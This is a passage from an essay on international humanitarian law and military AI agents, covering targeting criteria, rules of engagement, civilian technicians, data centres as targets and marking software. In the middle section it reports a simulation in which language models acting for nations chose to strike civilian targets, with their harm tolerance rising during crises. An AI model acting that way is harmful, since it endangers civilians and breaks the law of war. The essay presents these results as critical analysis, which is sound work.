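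Breaking off the attack is a better answer to the 2005 argument than it first appears, because IHL forbids many attacks but rarely requires one. An agent that holds its fire whenever its criteria don't settle whether to attack can therefore stay within the law without resolving the dilemma. But holding fire leaves the people the weapon was supposed to protect exposed, as it would have on 11 September 2001.

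### Do agents still work from fixed criteria?

Ronald Arkin tried to write the criteria down. His "ethical governor" is a program between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the weapon. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for instance that the target is inside a cemetery. It checks them against prohibitions taken from the laws of war, and any breach blocks the shot. It also checks that the rules of engagement call for force, not merely that nothing forbids it. Finally, the governor estimates the surrounding damage for different weapons and firing positions, and allows the robot to fire only if some combination keeps the damage within a limit that rises with the military importance of the target.

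Arkin's governor is not a counterexample to the Dutch authors' argument, since all its criteria are fixed in advance. Arkin added a safe default and a way to inspect the rules. The difficult judgements remain outside the program. People must decide how important a target is and how much harm that importance justifies, and Arkin assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets well enough and report their own uncertainty. On the Vincennes, a governor that received the false identification as a fact would have applied the right rules to a misidentified aircraft.

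Large language models fit the 2005 description less well, because nobody writes them a list of criteria for military objectives. A model can read an account of a particular bridge, column and deadline and assess that case, so the objection to "blanket" criteria does not apply to it in the same form. Training still shapes its answers in advance, and its developers cannot write out the standard it applies. A lawyer can review Arkin's list of prohibitions before the robot enters service, but has to rely largely on tests of behaviour to review a language model.

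In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran such a test at the Oxford Internet Institute. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, acted for nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. They chose actions turn by turn, and Drinkall recorded how often they struck civilian and dual-use targets and how many civilian deaths each choice implied.

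| | Gemini-2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian strikes per simulation** | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| **Average simulated civilian casualty value** | 17.6 | 28.4 |

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Their tolerance for harm also grew during a crisis, with the average casualty value across the models rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

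These results count against letting those models choose targets, but they have little bearing on the difficulty that worried the Dutch lawyers. The test counted attacks on plainly civilian objects separately from attacks on dual-use ones. Picking a plainly civilian target breaks an easy rule, which Arkin's governor would have enforced, and involves no fine point of Article 52. The models are also several generations old by late 2026, and Drinkall tested them without military adaptation. Newer ones may do much better.

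The difference between the models may be the more lasting result. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The officials who buy the software, like its designers, therefore help decide in advance how the dilemma is resolved.

### Control through orders

At a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that they did not commit to binding rules, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that they had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate such rules.

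Armed forces can set limits without waiting for a treaty. In their 2025 policy brief, Kwik, Zwanenburg, Took and Aarts looked at using rules of engagement and directives to control military AI. This is more practical than the answer Zwanenburg helped to write in 2005, because a commander can decide what a particular system may do on a particular mission without knowing whether machines can exercise judgement in general.

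Rafael, which manufactures the SPICE-250 bomb, has said, for example, that users decide through their policy and rules of engagement whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. A commander could forbid this near a town and allow it against ships far from any civilian traffic.

American forces have long used orders to handle proportionality in a similar way. Drinkall describes the "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. If it exceeds a set threshold, which was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. The threshold determines only how senior the person judging proportionality must be, so a strike below it can still be unlawful.

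Orders are also criteria fixed in advance, so the 2005 argument still partly applies to them. But a commander can write orders hours before a mission, for one area and one enemy, while an engineer must write criteria for every sea where the ship may sail. If the designers have built in settings that a commander can change, part of the dilemma returns from them to the chain of command. Orders can also be wrong, as the "assumed enemy" rule was, but General Crist could correct that rule with another order, without waiting for a new version of Aegis.

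## Agents, and the people who run them, as targets

An army that uses agents gives its enemy new things to attack, and that enemy, too, must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Zwanenburg and colleagues asked whether agents "or their human masters" could become targets. They gave the question only two paragraphs, but it matters more now than in 2005 because armed forces run much of their software on computers that private companies own and civilians maintain.

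### The civilian expert

The authors gave the example of a civilian expert who maintains the platform of a communications agent "without which the combat commander cannot function". He loses his protection from attack if this work counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, which no treaty defines. The authors cited the Rwanda tribunal's 2003 judgment against Laurent Semanza for readings with a high threshold, and a 2001 article by M. E. Guillory in the *Air Force Law Review* for a broader reading. The expert keeps his protection if direct participation means acts of war likely to cause actual harm to enemy troops and equipment, as a 1987 ICRC commentary defines it, but on a broad enough reading his job alone is enough to lose it. The authors did not choose between the readings.

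Four years later came the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which lawyers call the Interpretive Guidance. Under it, an act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act brings about that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
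- **Belligerent nexus.** The act is designed to support one party by harming another.

The expert probably meets the threshold, because military harm need not be grave or even violent, and the commander will use the network to attack. He usually meets the nexus test too, since it depends on the purpose of the operation rather than his private motives. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that his vehicle carries a bomb. A technician who replaces a disk in a commercial data centre, unaware that a military agent runs on it, is in much the same position.

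The remaining issue is causation, and the ICRC treats work that merely builds up or maintains a party's capacity to fight as indirect. None of its examples is software maintenance, but several are similar to it.

| Work on the agent | Direct causation? | Closest ICRC example |
|---|---|---|
| **Designing it** | No | Weapons research and design |
| **Keeping its platform running from day to day** | No | Supplying electricity or fuel |
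| **Preparing it for a particular raid** | Yes | Instructing troops for a specific operation |
| **Using it to pass on orders during an attack** | Yes | Radio operators in a drone strike |

Zwanenburg and colleagues stressed that the commander cannot do without the agent, but the ICRC does not treat indispensability as a test of direct participation. People who produce food or ammunition participate only indirectly, although an army cannot fight without these supplies. One of several lookouts at an ambush participates directly, even if the others could have managed alone. Distance is not a test either, since someone who flies a drone from another continent participates directly and a cook at the front does not.

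The expert therefore remains protected while doing routine maintenance, but probably loses that protection if he restarts the agent in mid-battle to keep target data flowing. He might do both in one shift, and since an enemy would have little chance of telling the two apart, the presumption in favour of protection would apply.

Even then, the enemy may attack the server room while he is inside if it is a military objective, but must count his likely death as civilian harm when judging proportionality. If the armed forces in effect give him a continuous combat role, he stops being a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time.

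Many military lawyers reject parts of this scheme. According to Michael Schmitt's critique, *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the drafting was so contentious that a significant number of the experts whom the ICRC consulted asked it to remove their names. The ICRC published the text as solely its own view.

Critics mainly object to the single-causal-step rule, under which someone who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop is generally still protected, while the person who plants it is not. They think both take part in the attack. The objection has some force for software, because an engineer who tunes a targeting agent for a three-month campaign isn't preparing any particular operation, yet every strike depends on his work. But if all work that materially helps an attack counted as direct participation, the enemy could lawfully shoot programmers,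 railway staff and munitions workers, and few civilians in a country at war would be safe.

Critics also complain of unequal treatment, because a soldier who maintains the same platform is a lawful target even when asleep, but a contractor is not. An army can therefore gain legal protection for its technicians by using contractors.

### When a server becomes a target

"Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law" (2005) noted that telecommunications networks can host civilian and military agents side by side. This became a practical legal issue on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A strike in Bahrain also damaged a third Amazon data centre nearby, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

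Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt applied the two-part definition of a military objective to these buildings in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They consider the first part, an effective contribution to military action, fairly easy to meet. A data centre meets it by storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI. But the building itself must be in military use, or be almost certain to be, so Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not prove that a particular site in the Gulf qualifies.

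No public information shows that any of the warring armed forces used these buildings. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Department of Defense premises, which makes storage in the Gulf unlikely. Running AI there is more plausible, because time-sensitive programs work better when the computers are close to the fighting.

If American forces in the region were relying on the buildings, damaging them offered a definite military advantage, which is the second part of the definition. Backup copies elsewhere would not change that, but they would reduce the advantage and so make it harder to justify much civilian harm.

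Iran had to settle both questions before it attacked. Klonowska and Schmitt quote its state television as saying that the strikes were meant to "identify" the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, while The Intercept (2026) reported that they were meant to "highlight" that role. An attacker who strikes a building to find out what it does has not verified the target, but one who strikes it to publicise its role may have had intelligence that he kept secret.

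Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no present or almost certain future military use, and that the public record is not enough for a definitive judgment. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, called the strikes likely war crimes. The public record supports Boulanin's view better, because a war crime also depends on what the people who ordered the strikes knew and intended.

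If a military agent was running in one of the buildings, however, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. When an attacker cannot separate the civilian parts of an object from the military part, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts in the proportionality assessment, while the ICRC does. On the American view, a bank's servers in the next rack would therefore not count. On either view, the attacker must count foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as harm to patients whose hospital loses its systems, but not the disruption to customers in Dubai who merely cannot open their banking app.

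Mobile agents make targeting harder because a server's status may change when a military agent arrives and again when it leaves, perhaps ten minutes later and before any drone could reach the building. The enemy cannot lawfully treat every computer the agent might visit as a target, because a computer's contribution to military action must be actual, not speculative. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept that a data centre could be targetable if it is currently training a language model that armed forces use in their operations, but that past use does not decide the matter.

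Zwanenburg and colleagues thought that civilian agents supplying information to military ones might unavoidably become targets. That is too pessimistic, because a weather program that answers a military agent's query becomes a military objective only if its answers make a real contribution to military action and losing them would hinder operations. Lawyers also still dispute whether data is an "object".

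### Marking software as military

The enemy could spare civilian software more easily if military software were marked. Under Article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I, fighters must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. The 2005 paper treats carrying weapons openly as sufficient, but the treaty allows this only when a fighter cannot distinguish himself in any other way. Software can neither distinguish itself from civilians nor carry weapons openly.

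The paper's substitute is a set of designated military internet addresses, an idea it credits to Schmitt's *Wired Warfare* (2002). Every computer on the Internet has a numerical address. If armed forces ran their agents only on computers whose addresses were known to be military, an enemy could check a computer's address before attacking and leave non-military computers alone.

This does not work for a mobile agent, because the address belongs to the computer and does not travel with the program. A military agent that moves to a university's server appears under the university's address, and a civilian agent that visits a military platform looks military. The authors proposed confining military agents to military platforms, but this gives up much of the mobility that made such agents attractive.

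A program could technically carry a mark, such as a digital signature in its code, but armed forces have little reason to use one. A fighter who breaks Article 44(3) may lose the right to be treated as a prisoner of war. Software cannot be taken prisoner, so a military mark would expose it to attack without any benefit.

The law also does not clearly require a mark. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, finds no duty to mark military websites or addresses. It warns, however, that making a military system look civilian in order to kill or injure an enemy may be perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in legal protection. Price (2020) adds that civilians do not need to wear a symbol to be protected. An attacker therefore cannot assume that an unmarked server is military.

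In Rule 121, the Tallinn experts did ask states to take feasible steps to shield civilian data and systems from attacks, for instance by keeping them apart from military ones. Some states already do this. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, in Iowa and Virginia, for the US Department of Defense. Amazon sells the department self-contained data centres that it can deploy away from civilian systems. South Korea runs its own defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. These arrangements apply the idea behind military addresses to whole buildings and have the same drawback for their owners, because a building that serves only the military is plainly a target.

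How far the duty goes is unsettled. Moffet and Travers hold that states must physically separate civilian data centres from those their forces use. In Just Security's analysis, the duty depends on what is practicable, and the analysis notes Israel's argument that commercial clouds offer computing power that Israel's own facilities lack. Even a state that accepts this argument should keep its targeting software out of data centres that also run hospital systems.

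Marking has advanced further for systems that the law specially protects. The first *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* already had rules on medical computers and their identification. The ICRC has since been developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross that hospitals and aid organisations could attach to their servers and data. The emblem reverses the 2005 proposal by marking what an enemy must spare. It has a better chance of adoption because its users want attackers to see it. But it covers few systems, and leaves out civilian ones such as those of banks and schools.

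### The companies in between

The 2005 paper warned suppliers that they might face prosecution. Physical attack now looks like the more immediate danger. After the Gulf strikes, an Iranian news agency listed dozens of regional facilities, including Microsoft and Google data centres, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". A Geneva Academy report (2025) found that technology companies had served warring parties, sometimes without knowing the risks to their property, staff and customers. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that suppliers will soon send civilian engineers to the battlefield to keep their systems working. Those engineers would come much closer to direct participation in hostilities than staff in a distant server hall.

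Zwanenburg returned to suppliers in the Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* (2024) and in a 2025 book chapter. He argues that IHL generally does not bind companies directly, though national laws may, but that companies have a moral duty to help ensure respect for it. They can write IHL into their contracts, use their influence on governments, or end the relationship. In 2025, for example, Microsoft cut an Israeli intelligence unit's access to cloud services that the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. A cloud company could also refuse to host targeting software in the same building as civilian services.

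A company can use the same power for reasons unrelated to the law. Pouw, Ducheine and colleagues (2025), in *Information and Communication Technology Companies on the Battlefield*, describe how Ukraine came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, to direct artillery and operate drones. In September 2022 Musk refused to let Ukraine use it for a surprise attack on Russian naval bases in Sevastopol, because he feared escalation. Naval bases are clearly military objectives, so his refusal did not serve the principle of distinction. A month later he threatened to cut the service unless the Pentagon paid for it, and the Pentagon eventually signed a contract to secure Ukraine's access.
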